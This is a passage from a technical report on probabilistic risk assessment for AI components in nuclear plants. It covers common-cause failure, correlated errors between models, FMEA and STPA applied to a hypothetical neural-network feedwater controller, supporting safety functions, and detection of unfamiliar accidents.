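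The harm grows if the plant uses the same tool on more equipment. A tool that misreads turbine records may misread the records of the main and auxiliary feedwater pumps in the same way. Suppose its recommendations double the frequency of turbine trips, the chance of losing main feedwater and the chance that auxiliary feedwater fails. The frequency of the accident sequence is the product of these three numbers, so it rises eightfold, from 1.2 to 9.6 per million years. An analyst who examined only one of the three changes would find a doubling.

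Faults in non-safety equipment have led to reactor shutdowns without any AI involved. In August 2006, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama shut the reactor down by hand after losing both recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core. The NRC (2007) explained in a letter that a control system failure had stopped both pumps, which were not safety equipment. The NRC also used the event in an information notice to warn other plants about non-safety equipment connected by Ethernet. According to the notice, as quoted by OODA Loop, the controller of a water purification unit failed at the same time as the pumps, despite its dual-redundant design.

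### The beta-factor model

If two channels each fail once in a thousand demands, they should fail together once in a million, provided that their failures are independent. The beta-factor model drops this condition. It divides each channel's failure probability, p, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable both channels at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. The pair fails if a shared cause occurs or if each channel fails for its own reasons:

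P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The worked example used this idea without naming it, with β at 5 percent and p at 1 in 100. With p at 0.001, the model gives these results:

| β | Probability that both channels fail | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.000001 | 1,000 times |
| 0.1 | about 0.0001 | about 10 times |
| 0.3 | about 0.0003 | about 3 times |
| 0.6 | about 0.0006 | less than 2 times |
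| 1 (always fail together) | 0.001 | none |

Even a small β removes most of the benefit of the second channel. A third channel exposed to the same shared causes would hardly help, because at β = 0.1 the probability that those causes alone disable all three is still 0.0001.

Nuclear analysts already apply the model to software. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) uses it for a digital reactor trip system with four divisions, which are separate sets of equipment that do the same job. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis* (2020) includes the shared failure of identical software in the fault tree of such a system and assumes that this failure always disables all four divisions.

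Analysts can choose a value for β using a scheme described in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022). They grade eight features of a system, add up the points and divide by 51,000. The result ranges from 0.001 for a system with the best grades throughout to 0.3 for one with the worst. Two channels that run the same neural network on the same readings fall outside this range. The network gives the same output in both, so any input that defeats one channel also defeats the other, and β is 1.

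Conventional software failed in this way at Britain's air traffic control in August 2023. A flight-plan computer received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. An ambiguous waypoint code led it to calculate that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and it shut itself down. The backup was in a separate place and had its own power and data feeds, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. It failed about 20 seconds later, according to BTW Media. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), as quoted in The Independent, found that the backup went through the same process "with the same result", which left staff to process flight plans by hand.

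Analysts have no value of p to put in the formula for AI components, since the regulators knew of no method for quantifying it. The model is still useful because, when β is much larger than p, a second channel reduces the failure probability by a factor of about 1/β, whatever p is. The benefit of a second channel therefore depends on how far below 1 designers can push β.

### What AI channels can share

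Systems with separate wiring and power supplies can still fail from several other shared causes. If two different neural networks read the same steam generator level sensor, a stuck sensor gives both the wrong level. Different layers of defence can also share an input. For example, the controller that regulates feedwater and the assistant that advises the crew might both use the same machine-learning estimate of the water level. If drift makes the estimate too high, the controller supplies too little water and the assistant wrongly reports that there is enough. The conventional protection system should still trip the reactor if it has its own sensors.

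Training data are another shared cause of failure. Real accidents are so rare that developers mostly have to simulate them. Two teams that use the same simulator will train the same physics errors into their models, even if the teams work independently and their models look quite different.

Buying from different suppliers is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a study of AI tools that write and test software, notes that vendors train on overlapping public data, adapt the same base models and use the same test suites. It recommends measuring independence directly, and again after every model update. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that a count of providers or model families may overstate a system's diversity.

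Many plants may also use the same model, and the regulators note the potential for common-cause failure across multiple reactor facilities. A PRA normally covers a single site, so it could treat a faulty update as one plant's problem even if ten plants had installed it on the same day. If a shared controller tripped several reactors during the same heatwave, the sudden loss of generation could disturb the grid just when each of those plants needed outside power to run its cooling pumps.

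One advantage of wide use is that harm shows up sooner in pooled records. If ten plants together expect ten turbine trips a year and have twenty, chance is a poor explanation, because the probability of twenty or more is only about 0.3 percent. But the plants get this benefit only if they pool their trip records and note which version of the tool each was using.

### How different are separately trained models?

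Two networks can err on the same inputs even if their developers share nothing, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose both networks are always right on the same 99.8 percent of inputs, and each has an even chance of error on the other 0.2 percent. Each network then errs on an average of 1 in 1,000 inputs. Both err on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 5 in 10,000 of all inputs, which is 500 times as often as if their errors were independent.

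Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured this effect with pairs of small image-recognition networks. They calculated the correlation between the networks' errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 when the networks always err together. If each network errs with a small probability p, both are wrong with probability of about ρp + p², which is almost the same as the beta-factor formula.

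When both networks learned from the same pictures of handwritten letters, the correlation between their errors (ρ) was 0.71. Giving them entirely separate sets of pictures reduced it to about 0.58. For colour photographs, the same change reduced it from about 0.74 to 0.65. Changing the design of one network made almost no difference. When the networks saw the same objects from different directions, to imitate different sensors, their errors were less correlated but still far from independent. Training networks specifically to make different errors brought the average correlation down to zero but made the individual networks less accurate.

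If each network fails with probability 0.001 and the correlation between their failures is 0.6, adding a second network reduces the failure probability by less than half. Gottschalk and colleagues show that demonstrating a low enough correlation takes roughly as many test cases as testing the whole system directly. For a target of one failure in a million, either approach requires several million cases with known answers.

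Models that use different learning methods can also make the same errors. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, with a method that looks up the most similar past cases. Both learned from the same records of attacks on computer networks. One was wrong in 19.3 percent of cases and the other in 19.7 percent. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong in 3.8 percent of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4 percent. So when one was wrong, the other was also wrong about 70 percent of the time.

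The system also treated disagreement between the two methods as a warning, much as operators compare redundant instruments. Of the dangerous errors, in which the system rated an attack as less severe than it was, 90.6 percent occurred when the two methods agreed. This is partly because the system took the more severe rating whenever they disagreed, but it still shows that comparing two models gives no warning of the errors they share. A stronger random forest made the problem slightly worse because the two methods disagreed less often and their errors became more correlated.

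Evidence on language models points the same way. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of models, run in sequence, on a total of 18,000 tasks. When a pair consisted of two copies of one model, both copies failed on 90 percent of the tasks where at least one did. Replacing one copy with a different model made the failures less correlated, but choosing that model from another vendor brought no measurable further benefit. This is a preprint by independent researchers, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and reported that the one about vendors failed.

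*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

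Before language models wrote code, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar pattern in programs written by twelve language models. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share was below 30 percent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 coincident failures among 48 programs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

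Better voting rules cannot correct errors that every model makes. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), which combined models and camera views in a driving simulator, points out that no rule can recover an object that every detector missed. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), many high-risk errors by groups of three medical models were unanimous. The groups tended to perform like their average member and did not reliably beat the best one.

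None of these studies used nuclear data, and most of the models made errors far more often than would be acceptable in a safety system. Some of the shared errors surely came from illegible inputs, such as a badly written letter. Plant signals may be less ambiguous, in which case ρ could be lower. But both McDonnell and colleagues and the comparison of 71 language models found that errors became more correlated as accuracy improved. A designer who claims a β of 0.1 for two learned channels therefore needs measurements from the actual models, including tests on unfamiliar plant conditions. Separate training data and different sensors seem to reduce shared errors more than a different network design or another vendor does. It is probably better to pair an AI component with a conventional channel that trips the reactor on a measured pressure limit than with a second AI component, because the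 conventional channel has no training data in common with it.

### Treating AI as a dependent failure

Valiaveedu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presented a paper at PSAM 18, a 2026 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, whose abstract proposes treating AI as a "dependent failure mode" instead of assuming it fails independently of other layers. An analyst would then ask how likely each remaining layer is to fail once the AI has failed in a particular situation.

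The proposal is sound, but the paper hardly develops it. It gives no conditional probabilities or values for β. The closest it comes is a list of ten attributes of data and models, such as whether the dataset includes rare events. Valiaveedu argues that a deficiency in one of these can affect everything the AI does, from prediction to monitoring, however good the individual subsystems are, which is in effect a qualitative description of common-cause failure.

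Most of the paper distinguishes operability from functionality. To check operability, which is deterministic, engineers specify what the system must do for given inputs, such as switching on the ventilation at a certain temperature, and confirm that it does. Functionality is the probability that the system will perform its task across the conditions it will meet. Valiaveedu suggests dividing the inputs into ranges, testing the network many times in each and using the failure probabilities in the PRA, though his table for recording them has three temperature ranges and no numbers.

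The distinction helps explain why a working AI component can still be dangerous. The network that estimates a pump bearing's temperature may pass every prescribed check and still give poor estimates for a new type of bearing. It would then be operable in Valiaveedu's sense but have lost much of its functionality. The terms could confuse plant staff because US technical specifications already call equipment "operable" when it can perform its specified safety function.

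A more serious limitation is that both concepts describe one component at a time. Two channels can pass the same operability checks and each have a failure probability of 0.001, but the probability that both fail could be anything from zero to 0.001, depending on how their failures overlap. Engineers can determine this probability only by testing the channels together on the same inputs.

Valiaveedu's most practical suggestion is a "Guardian Angel", a conventional system that runs in parallel and takes over when risk rises. His examples include emergency diesel generators and the reactor protection system. This fits the regulators' advice to let more robust equipment deal with an AI failure, but its effectiveness depends on what triggers the takeover. If the trigger is the AI component's own confidence level, a confident error will keep the backup switched off. A protection system that compares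 readings from its own sensors with fixed limits does not have this weakness.

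## Methods for finding AI failure modes

Analysts can't estimate how often an AI component fails until they know which failures to count. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the usual bottom-up method, looks for failures by going through a system part by part. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a newer top-down method, starts with the accidents analysts want to prevent. The example below applies both to a learned controller for steam generator feedwater to show how they differ.

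### A hypothetical feedwater controller

Suppose a pressurised water reactor uses a neural network to keep the right amount of water in one of its steam generators. Once a second, the network reads the water level, the feedwater flow and temperature, the steam flow and the reactor's power, then sets the opening of the main feedwater valve. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on a simulator and froze its weights. A conventional protection system with its own level sensors trips the reactor if the level gets too low, and trips the turbine and shuts off main feedwater if the level gets too high. The crew can switch the network off and set the valve by hand.

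Controlling the water level in a steam generator is difficult because the measured level can rise while the amount of water falls, and vice versa. When the turbine suddenly draws more steam, the pressure in the generator drops and the bubbles in the boiling water expand. This raises the measured level even though the generator is losing water, an effect called swell. When a lot of cold water enters, the bubbles collapse and the measured level falls for a while even though the generator contains more water, which is called shrink. A good controller must therefore sometimes add water while the measured level is rising.

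### FMEA: starting from the parts

Analysts begin an FMEA by listing the system's parts and what each should do. For each part, they ask how it could fail, what the failure would do to the plant, what could cause it, and how anyone would notice. A short FMEA of the feedwater controller might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect on the plant | How staff would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
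| Level sensor | Sticks at a normal value | Blocked sensing line | Network ignores a falling level; reactor trips | Comparison with another sensor |
| Network | No output | Processor stops | Valve stays where it was; crew takes over | Watchdog timer alarm |
| Network | Wrong output: valve too far closed | Drift, unfamiliar input or learned shortcut | Level falls; reactor trips | Perhaps only from the falling level |
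| Network | Rapidly changing output | No penalty for valve movement in the reward | Valve wears out and sticks | Records of valve position |
| Feedwater valve | Sticks open | Worn parts | Generator overfills; turbine trips | Valve position does not match the command |

Analysts can start from an existing list of failure modes. NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls* compares eleven sets of failure modes and merges them into one set of nine: no output when needed, output when not needed, a wrong value, wrong timing, wrong duration, intermittent output, rapid fluctuation, interference with another system, and arbitrary behaviour that can upset redundant equipment. The list describes outputs, so it suits neural networks as well as ordinary software. However, the NRC staff warned that a particular system may have failure modes that are not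 on the list.

Many analysts also score each row. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) describes a version in which they rate the failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number. A stopped processor might score 5 × 3 × 1 = 15 and a wrong output 7 × 3 × 8 = 168, so the analysts would deal with the wrong output first. But the likelihood score for the wrong output would be a guess, whereas maintenance records could support the one for the processor. Multiplying can also rank a rare disaster (10 × 1 × 8 = 80) below a common nuisance (4 × 5 × 5 = 100). A PRA needs frequencies and probabilities, so its analysts will find the rows more useful than the scores.

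The most important row in the table, "valve too far closed", is also the least informative, because it omits the plant conditions in which the network makes this error. A single row can cover very different problems. A simplified medical example in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to three: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input.

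Analysts can study failures of conventional equipment in more detail by dividing it into smaller components. NRC's *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (2009) describes a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) of a computer-based feedwater controller without AI that went down to individual signal converters. Dividing a neural network in the same way leads to its weights, and Adelard considers it very difficult or meaningless to attribute a failure to particular weights.

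### STPA: starting from the losses

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on the view that accidents come from inadequate control of a system, whether or not a part has broken.

First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or dangerous system states, that could lead to them. For the feedwater controller, the losses include core damage and a wrecked turbine. One hazard is too little water in the steam generator to carry away the core's heat. Another is so much water that some reaches the turbine through the steam pipes. A third is overcooling the reactor's own coolant, which speeds up the chain reaction.

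Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram showing who or what controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The crew controls the network by switching it on or off, the network controls the valve, and the valve controls the flow into the steam generator. Sensors send feedback to both the network and the crew. The developers who retrain the network belong in the diagram too.

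The third step is to take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA provides four types of unsafe control action. Here is one of each for the action "add water":

| Type | Unsafe action | Why it is dangerous | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The network adds no water when the turbine suddenly draws more steam | The reading rises because of swell while the generator loses water | Swell was too weak in the training simulator |
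| Given when harmful | The network adds water to a steam generator whose steam pipe has broken | The water boils away through the break and overcools the reactor coolant | The training runs included no broken pipes |
| Wrongly timed | The network opens the valve a minute after one of two feedwater pumps stops | The level reaches the trip limit before the extra water arrives | Both pumps always ran during training |
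| Applied too long | The network keeps the valve wide open until a low reading recovers | Cold water keeps the reading low because of shrink, and the generator overfills | Feedwater was always warmer during training |

An action can also be the wrong size, such as opening the valve to 10 percent when the plant needs 40. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), which adapts STPA to reinforcement learning, includes wrong size among the common unsafe actions of learned controllers. Its worked example puts wrong size under the fourth type of unsafe action, which normally covers duration.

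The fourth step is to identify why each unsafe action might occur. The cause may lie in the controller or in the feedback it receives. In the swell case, the sensor correctly reports a rising level, but the network learned its response from a simulator with weaker swell. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes how to trace such causes to problems in development, such as inaccurate labels, polluted data or too little training. The method builds on the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which analysts apply guidewords such as "more" and "less" to each part of a process.

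According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), analysts studying human controllers look for missing or unclear feedback, a wrong idea of how the system behaves, and errors in procedures. A crew that sees the level reading rise during swell might think the network has added too much water and not intervene while the steam generator dries out.

In the last step, analysts turn each unsafe action into a requirement. For the swell case, the requirement might be that feedwater flow must not stay more than 10 percent below steam flow for longer than 20 seconds, whatever the level reading. Engineers can test this and a conventional device could enforce it, unlike a requirement that "the network must control the level well".

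### What each method misses

In the swell case, no part has failed. The sensor is accurate, the network calculates as trained, and the valve responds correctly. An analyst who asks only how each part could break will probably miss it. The NRC staff also learned that a digital system can behave in unwanted ways without any failure. According to their letter, the US industry paid for EPRI's research on other methods because some digital systems in plants had behaved unexpectedly even after extensive FMEAs.

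FMEA is still useful. It makes analysts go through every part, so they are more likely to notice a loose connector or a blocked sensing line that does not appear in a control diagram. According to the NRC letter, a Korean research institute also applied software FMEA to a small critical module and found a defect that testing and formal verification could not. The institute did not claim that the method would work for larger systems, and the NRC staff found no sound technical basis for requiring plants to use it.

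STPA takes a lot of work. If ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether both pumps are running, matter to the feedwater controller, they can combine in 1,024 ways. With four types of unsafe action, that makes 4,096 cases to judge for the "add water" command alone. In practice, experts pick the combinations that seem dangerous and may overlook some. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that the cost and the need for experts have mostly confined STPA to safety-critical fields such as aviation.

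STPA also gives no probabilities. A broken steam pipe and a stopped pump each get one row in the table, although pumps stop far more often than steam pipes break. Analysts also cannot show that their list of unsafe actions is complete. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their own version has this limitation. They add that they can find statistical links between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of why the network acts as it does.

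### The Idaho framework

Idaho National Laboratory has developed a framework for assessing the risks of digital control and protection systems. The hazard-analysis part, called RESHA, puts the unsafe actions from STPA into a fault tree, where a PRA can use them. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* describes seven steps:

1. Analysts gather drawings and descriptions of the system.
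2. They build a fault tree of the hardware, with the failure of the whole system at the top.
3. They draw the control structure one layer of redundancy at a time and look for unsafe control actions in each layer.
4. They add the relevant unsafe actions to the fault tree as software failures. For example, "signal not given" has no place in a tree about a system that starts when it should not.
5. They add common-cause failures for each group of identical components.
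6. They find the smallest combinations of failures that defeat the system, starting with any single failure that can do so alone.
7. They look for the causes of these failures and for ways to remove them.

The third step differs from ordinary STPA, in which analysts leave redundant equipment out of the diagram and consider it only when they look for causes. By then they may have overlooked a failure that disables all the copies at once.

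The Idaho team applied RESHA to a reactor trip system with four divisions and a system that starts emergency equipment. Both use conventional software and resemble designs in modern plants such as the South Korean APR-1400. In the team's calculations for the trip system, the main contributor to failure was control rods that mechanically failed to drop, and shared software failures had no significant effect. The team attributes this result to the system's redundancy and the reliability of its digital parts. The result depends on low estimated failure probabilities for the software, so it is weak evidence about neural networks, for which nobody has comparable estimates.

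The first four steps of RESHA could accommodate the feedwater network fairly easily, since "adds no water during swell" can go into a fault tree like any other unsafe action. The fifth step would need to change, because networks with different designs can share a training simulator even though they are not identical components.

Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, partly do this by also grouping components that share inputs, functional requirements or designs. It would make sense to group components by shared training data too. They also explore using GPT-4 models to do parts of an STPA of a car's emergency braking and of one channel of the APR-1400's protection system. That could save experts time, but the experts would still have to look for hazards that the language model left out.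 They caution that their analyses demonstrate methods and do not fully reflect any real control system.

### Searching for failures by simulation

An STPA can identify swell as dangerous, but it doesn't show how sudden the swell must be to make the network respond wrongly. Engineers can find this out by connecting the network to a plant simulator and varying the conditions.

The NRC's feedwater project needed simulation even though the controller it studied did not use AI. The controller had a main and a backup computer, each reading duplicate sensors for water level, feedwater flow and steam flow. Analysts first tried to work out the effects of component failures by hand. They often could not tell what a single failure would do, because the software was complex and documentation was lacking, and they could not work out the effects of combined failures. So they wrote a program that ran the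 controller's own software, introduced failures one at a time and then in combination, and checked whether automatic control continued. In one sequence, the loss of a level sensor makes the backup computer take over. A false alarm from the backup's watchdog timer then switches the valve and pump controllers to manual.

The search revealed two potential design weaknesses that the plant's hazards analysis had not identified. One involved differences in signal delays. In the other, both computers were in tracking mode, in which a computer copies the current control signals instead of calculating its own. The team also found that the effects of failures can depend on the order in which they occur, which an ordinary FMEA table does not show.

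The team had only placeholders for software faults, and its program did not model the plant's physics. Engineers testing a learned controller would need such a model, because the network's next output depends on how the water level responds to its previous output. Another NRC project used a feedwater controller as a benchmark for methods that model how controller and plant interact over time, and showed how to incorporate the results into an existing plant's PRA.

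Senczyszyn and colleagues tried a search of this kind on a simulated delivery drone. They trained a neural network to fly the whole mission, then tested it separately on one part, avoiding an obstacle. In still air, the drone passed a single tree on all 20 flights. Its success rate was 95 percent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 percent at 9 and 40 percent at 18. With three trees in a cluster and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent.

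The drone also came closer to the tree than the 25-centimetre minimum on some of the successful flights in still air. Counting only crashes would not have shown this, so engineers should record how close each run comes to a limit as well as whether it crosses that limit.

The researchers concluded that the drone was safe to use around obstacles like those in training, in winds up to 4.5 metres per second. That conclusion seems generous, because even 20 flights without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers then planned further training in stronger winds, but the paper gives no results for the retrained drone.

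A search on the feedwater network could vary six quantities: reactor power, the rate of change in steam demand, feedwater temperature, the error in the water level reading, signal delay and the valve's response time. Testing every combination of ten values for each would take a million runs, or 58 days on one computer at five seconds per run. Engineers could instead start with five values for each, which would take less than a day, and then test more closely spaced values wherever the water level came close to a trip limit. They might find that the network controls the level properly during a rapid rise in steam demand or when the feedwater is cold, but overfills the steam generator when both happen together.

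Such a search can miss failures that lie between the tested values, and it can't find those that depend on a quantity engineers didn't vary. The simulator may also be wrong. If it understates swell and the developers used it to train the network, the network will handle the simulated swell well, and the search won't show how it handles real swell. Engineers should at least check the results against a different simulator or records of real transients. They also shouldn't treat the share of runs that fail as a failure probability, because they choose many of the test conditions for their difficulty, and the plant may rarely encounter them.

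### Linking AI pathologies to risk assessment

The methods so far rely on analysts to think of AI-specific causes, such as drift or a learned shortcut. Adelard outlines a four-phase process for including its "pathologies" in a risk assessment.

In the scoping phase, analysts decide what to include in the system. Adelard recommends examining the whole system around the AI before focusing on the AI component. *Beyond the ML Model* warns that the results of an analysis can differ drastically with its scope. If analysts of the feedwater controller include only the network and its sensors, they leave out the crew that relies on the controller and the developers who might retrain the network.

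The modelling phase produces several descriptions of the same system, such as models of its architecture, control structure, user tasks and supply chain. Each can reveal different problems. For instance, a supply-chain diagram, but not a wiring diagram, might show that one vendor used the same simulator to train both the feedwater network and the crew's diagnostic assistant.

Analysts then question each link in these descriptions to identify hazards. They can apply HAZOP guidewords to data flows and check the wider system for known pathologies. For drift, they might ask who tells the developers when the plant replaces a feedwater heater. For excessive trust, they might ask whether the crew still checks the level after a year of good performance.

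In the last phase, analysts decide which risks to accept and when to repeat the analysis, for example after the AI is retrained. They also need criteria for judging whether they have covered enough of the known AI pathologies.

Adelard outlines the process but does not apply it to a nuclear case. Until researchers compile the collection of pathologies that Adelard has called for, and matching guidewords, two competent teams could analyse the same feedwater controller and produce quite different lists of failure modes.

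### What to pass on to the risk assessment

PRA analysts can't use an entry like "the AI gives a wrong output". They need to know what the plant is doing at the time, what happens next, and what could still stop the accident. The feedwater analysis could provide these entries:

| Type of entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Initiating event | The network overfills the steam generator when steam demand rises quickly and feedwater is cold |
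| Component failure | The network sets the wrong flow after a reactor trip, and the plant loses main feedwater |
| Dependency | The network and the crew's diagnostic assistant learned from the same simulator |
| Supporting safety function | Equipment checks that the feedwater temperature is within the range used in training |
| Human action | The crew switches off the network and sets the valve by hand before the level reaches a trip limit |

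A supporting safety function is a task that a critical safety function depends on. Here, the critical function is removing heat from the core. The human action can also be harmful. A crew that sees the network add water while the level reading rises may switch the network off, even though it is responding correctly to swell.

Analysts also need to keep track of which entries share a cause. Suppose the network overfills the steam generator once in ten years. The protection system then trips the turbine and shuts off main feedwater, so the plant has a turbine trip and has also lost its main feedwater. In the worked example at the start, only one turbine trip in ten led to that loss. With the same figures for auxiliary feedwater and the crew, the frequency of core damage from overfilling is:

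0.1 per year × 1 × 0.0006 × 0.02 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year

The overfilling contributes as much as all the ordinary turbine trips in that example, although those trips happen ten times as often. An analyst who recorded it as an ordinary turbine trip would underestimate its contribution by a factor of ten.

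## Safety functions that an AI component makes necessary

According to the feedwater analysis, the plant needs equipment that checks whether the feedwater temperature is within the range used to train the AI, a check that a plant without AI doesn't need. Engineers disagree about whether such tasks should rank alongside core cooling as critical safety functions or below it, and the ranking affects how much proof a regulator would expect.

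### Does AI add to the list of critical functions?

One view is that physics determines a plant's critical safety functions. Fuel produces decay heat whatever software runs the plant, so these functions stay the same and AI adds only supporting ones. Bye (2026), who works on the Halden research project in Norway, comes close to this view in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, arguing that the final requirements for safety and reliability do not change when the technology does.

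The other view is that some new tasks deserve equal rank. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* that the essential criterion for high automation is an acceptably low risk when control passes between AI and people. They define an "automation hazard" as an inadequate transfer that leads to a loss of control over radiological hazards. In their example, which did not involve AI, operators at Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010 did not complete a transfer of control rods from automatic to manual control, and the reactor's power rose too far within about 40 seconds. Three Mile Island could support the same case for trustworthy information about the plant.

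Past practice supports the narrower list of safety functions. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required a display of five functions but did not make "correct information" a sixth. Software has not changed these lists so far, although they do vary with the reactor. For example, a draft for an NRC advisory committee organises the novel features of a plant with Xe-100 reactors around five safety functions required for that design.

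The worked example gives a stricter test. Core damage after a turbine trip had a frequency of 1.2 per million years, assuming the crew fails to start feed and bleed 2 times in 100. If false information from an AI component makes the crew fail every time, the frequency rises fifty-fold, to 60 per million years. If auxiliary feedwater also depends on that information for its start signal, it fails too, and the frequency rises to 0.1 per year.

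The importance of trustworthy information depends on how many layers of protection rely on it. It seems best not to add it to the list of critical functions, because a plant can survive a week of bad AI output if other equipment keeps cooling the core, but not a week without cooling. A supporting function that several layers share should still meet the same standard of proof as the cooling equipment.

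### Seven supporting functions

The table applies seven supporting functions to the hypothetical feedwater network. The numbers are illustrative. "Conventional control" means the plant's previous controller, or the crew if there was no previous controller.

| Function | How it works | Trigger | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking inputs | Software compares each reading with its normal range and with duplicate sensors | Two level sensors differ by more than 5 percent | Conventional control |
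| Recognising out-of-distribution conditions | A detector measures how far the readings, taken together, lie from the training data | The distance exceeds a threshold | Conventional control |
| Bounding outputs | A conventional device limits the valve command | Feedwater stays more than 10 percent below steam flow for 20 seconds | Valve at the nearest permitted opening |
| Detecting drift | Software tracks the average error in water level over several weeks | The average error is double that in the acceptance tests | Conventional control until engineers retest the network |
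| Switching to a conventional controller | A monitor connects the valve to the previous controller | Another check fails, or the level nears a trip limit | The previous controller holds the level |
| Preserving independent indications | Separate sensors feed a display that no AI processes | None, because the display is always on | The crew can see the level and trip the reactor |
| Controlling model updates | Staff install only tested versions and keep the previous one | Any change to the weights, the training data or related equipment | The last approved version, or conventional control |

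Each of these functions can fail too. A range check detects a sensor that reads off the scale but not one stuck at a normal value. Comparing duplicate sensors detects the stuck one, unless both sensors share a blocked sensing line.

Stricter checks risk rejecting good data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using measurements from 92 operating cycles of SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. At the start of each cycle, staff insert copper wires into the core by hand, then measure the radioactivity along each wire to find how the neutrons are distributed. A badly inserted wire gives a false profile that may resemble a real anomaly in the core.

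The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that compress and then reconstruct a signal, on the measured profiles. A poor reconstruction suggests a badly inserted wire. The method worked better for fuel in the centre of the core than at the edge. Someone has to follow up on each rejected reading, because it may be the first sign of a real fault.

Similar methods can expose falsified readings. *An Unsupervised Deep Explainable AI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks* (2025) uses an autoencoder to detect attacks that replay old recordings as live data. Developers need only normal data to train it, so it can flag anomalies nobody has seen before. They must still choose how large an error counts as suspicious.

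For the false-data tests on PUR-1 signals, *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* combines two thresholds on average error, 0.07 over 5 seconds and 0.04 over 60 seconds. The detector caught every fake shutdown once the falsified power began to fall. Most of its false alarms came shortly before the fake shutdown, when false data was already being injected, so operators might not mind them.

### How well detectors recognise an unfamiliar accident

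Readings can pass every individual check and still form a combination unlike anything in the training data, such as a rapid rise in steam demand while the feedwater is cold. *Application of Open Set Recognition Method for Neural Network-based Models* (Kim, Chae and Koo, 2024) tested OpenMax, a method that lets an accident classifier label an input "untrained".

OpenMax uses the scores that a network computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. For each known accident n, it measures how far the new scores lie from the average scores for that accident. It then estimates ωₙ, the share of correctly classified training examples that lie closer to the average. Finally, it moves that share of each score vₙ into a new category, numbered 0, for untrained accidents:

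v′ₙ = (1 − ωₙ)vₙ and v′₀ = Σ ωₙvₙ

In the earlier pump example, scores of 2, 6, 1 and 1 produced a 97 percent probability of an unbalanced shaft. If every ω is 0.5, those scores become 1, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, and "untrained" gets a score of 5. Softmax gives "untrained" 85 percent and an unbalanced shaft about 12 percent. If every ω is 0.2, an unbalanced shaft is still the most probable result, at 88 percent.

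The team simulated three types of accident in a pressurised water reactor: a coolant leak, a ruptured steam generator tube and a broken steam pipe. They trained nine classifiers, each on two of the three types, and every classifier identified its two types perfectly. With OpenMax added, the classifiers recognised every leak or tube rupture as untrained when that type had been left out of their training.

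The detection rate for broken steam pipes depended on the activation function, a small formula applied inside the network. The three functions tested gave rates of 99.06, 89.38 and 37.77 percent. The worst classifier therefore labelled about six in ten steam pipe breaks as some other accident, and its developers could not have known this from its perfect score on the accidents it was trained on. OpenMax reduced accuracy on the trained accidents by at most 1.43 percentage points.

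Even the good figures are probably optimistic. Kim and colleagues varied one of OpenMax's settings and reported the best results, but finding the best setting requires examples of the missing accident, which a plant would not have. They suggest leaving out each known accident in turn and choosing a setting that works reasonably well for all of them. The rates may be even lower in real plants. Cho and Lee warn in *Robust Abnormality Diagnosis Model Considering Nuclear Power Plants Data Trends* that diagnosis models may perform worse there because simulator data differ from plant data.

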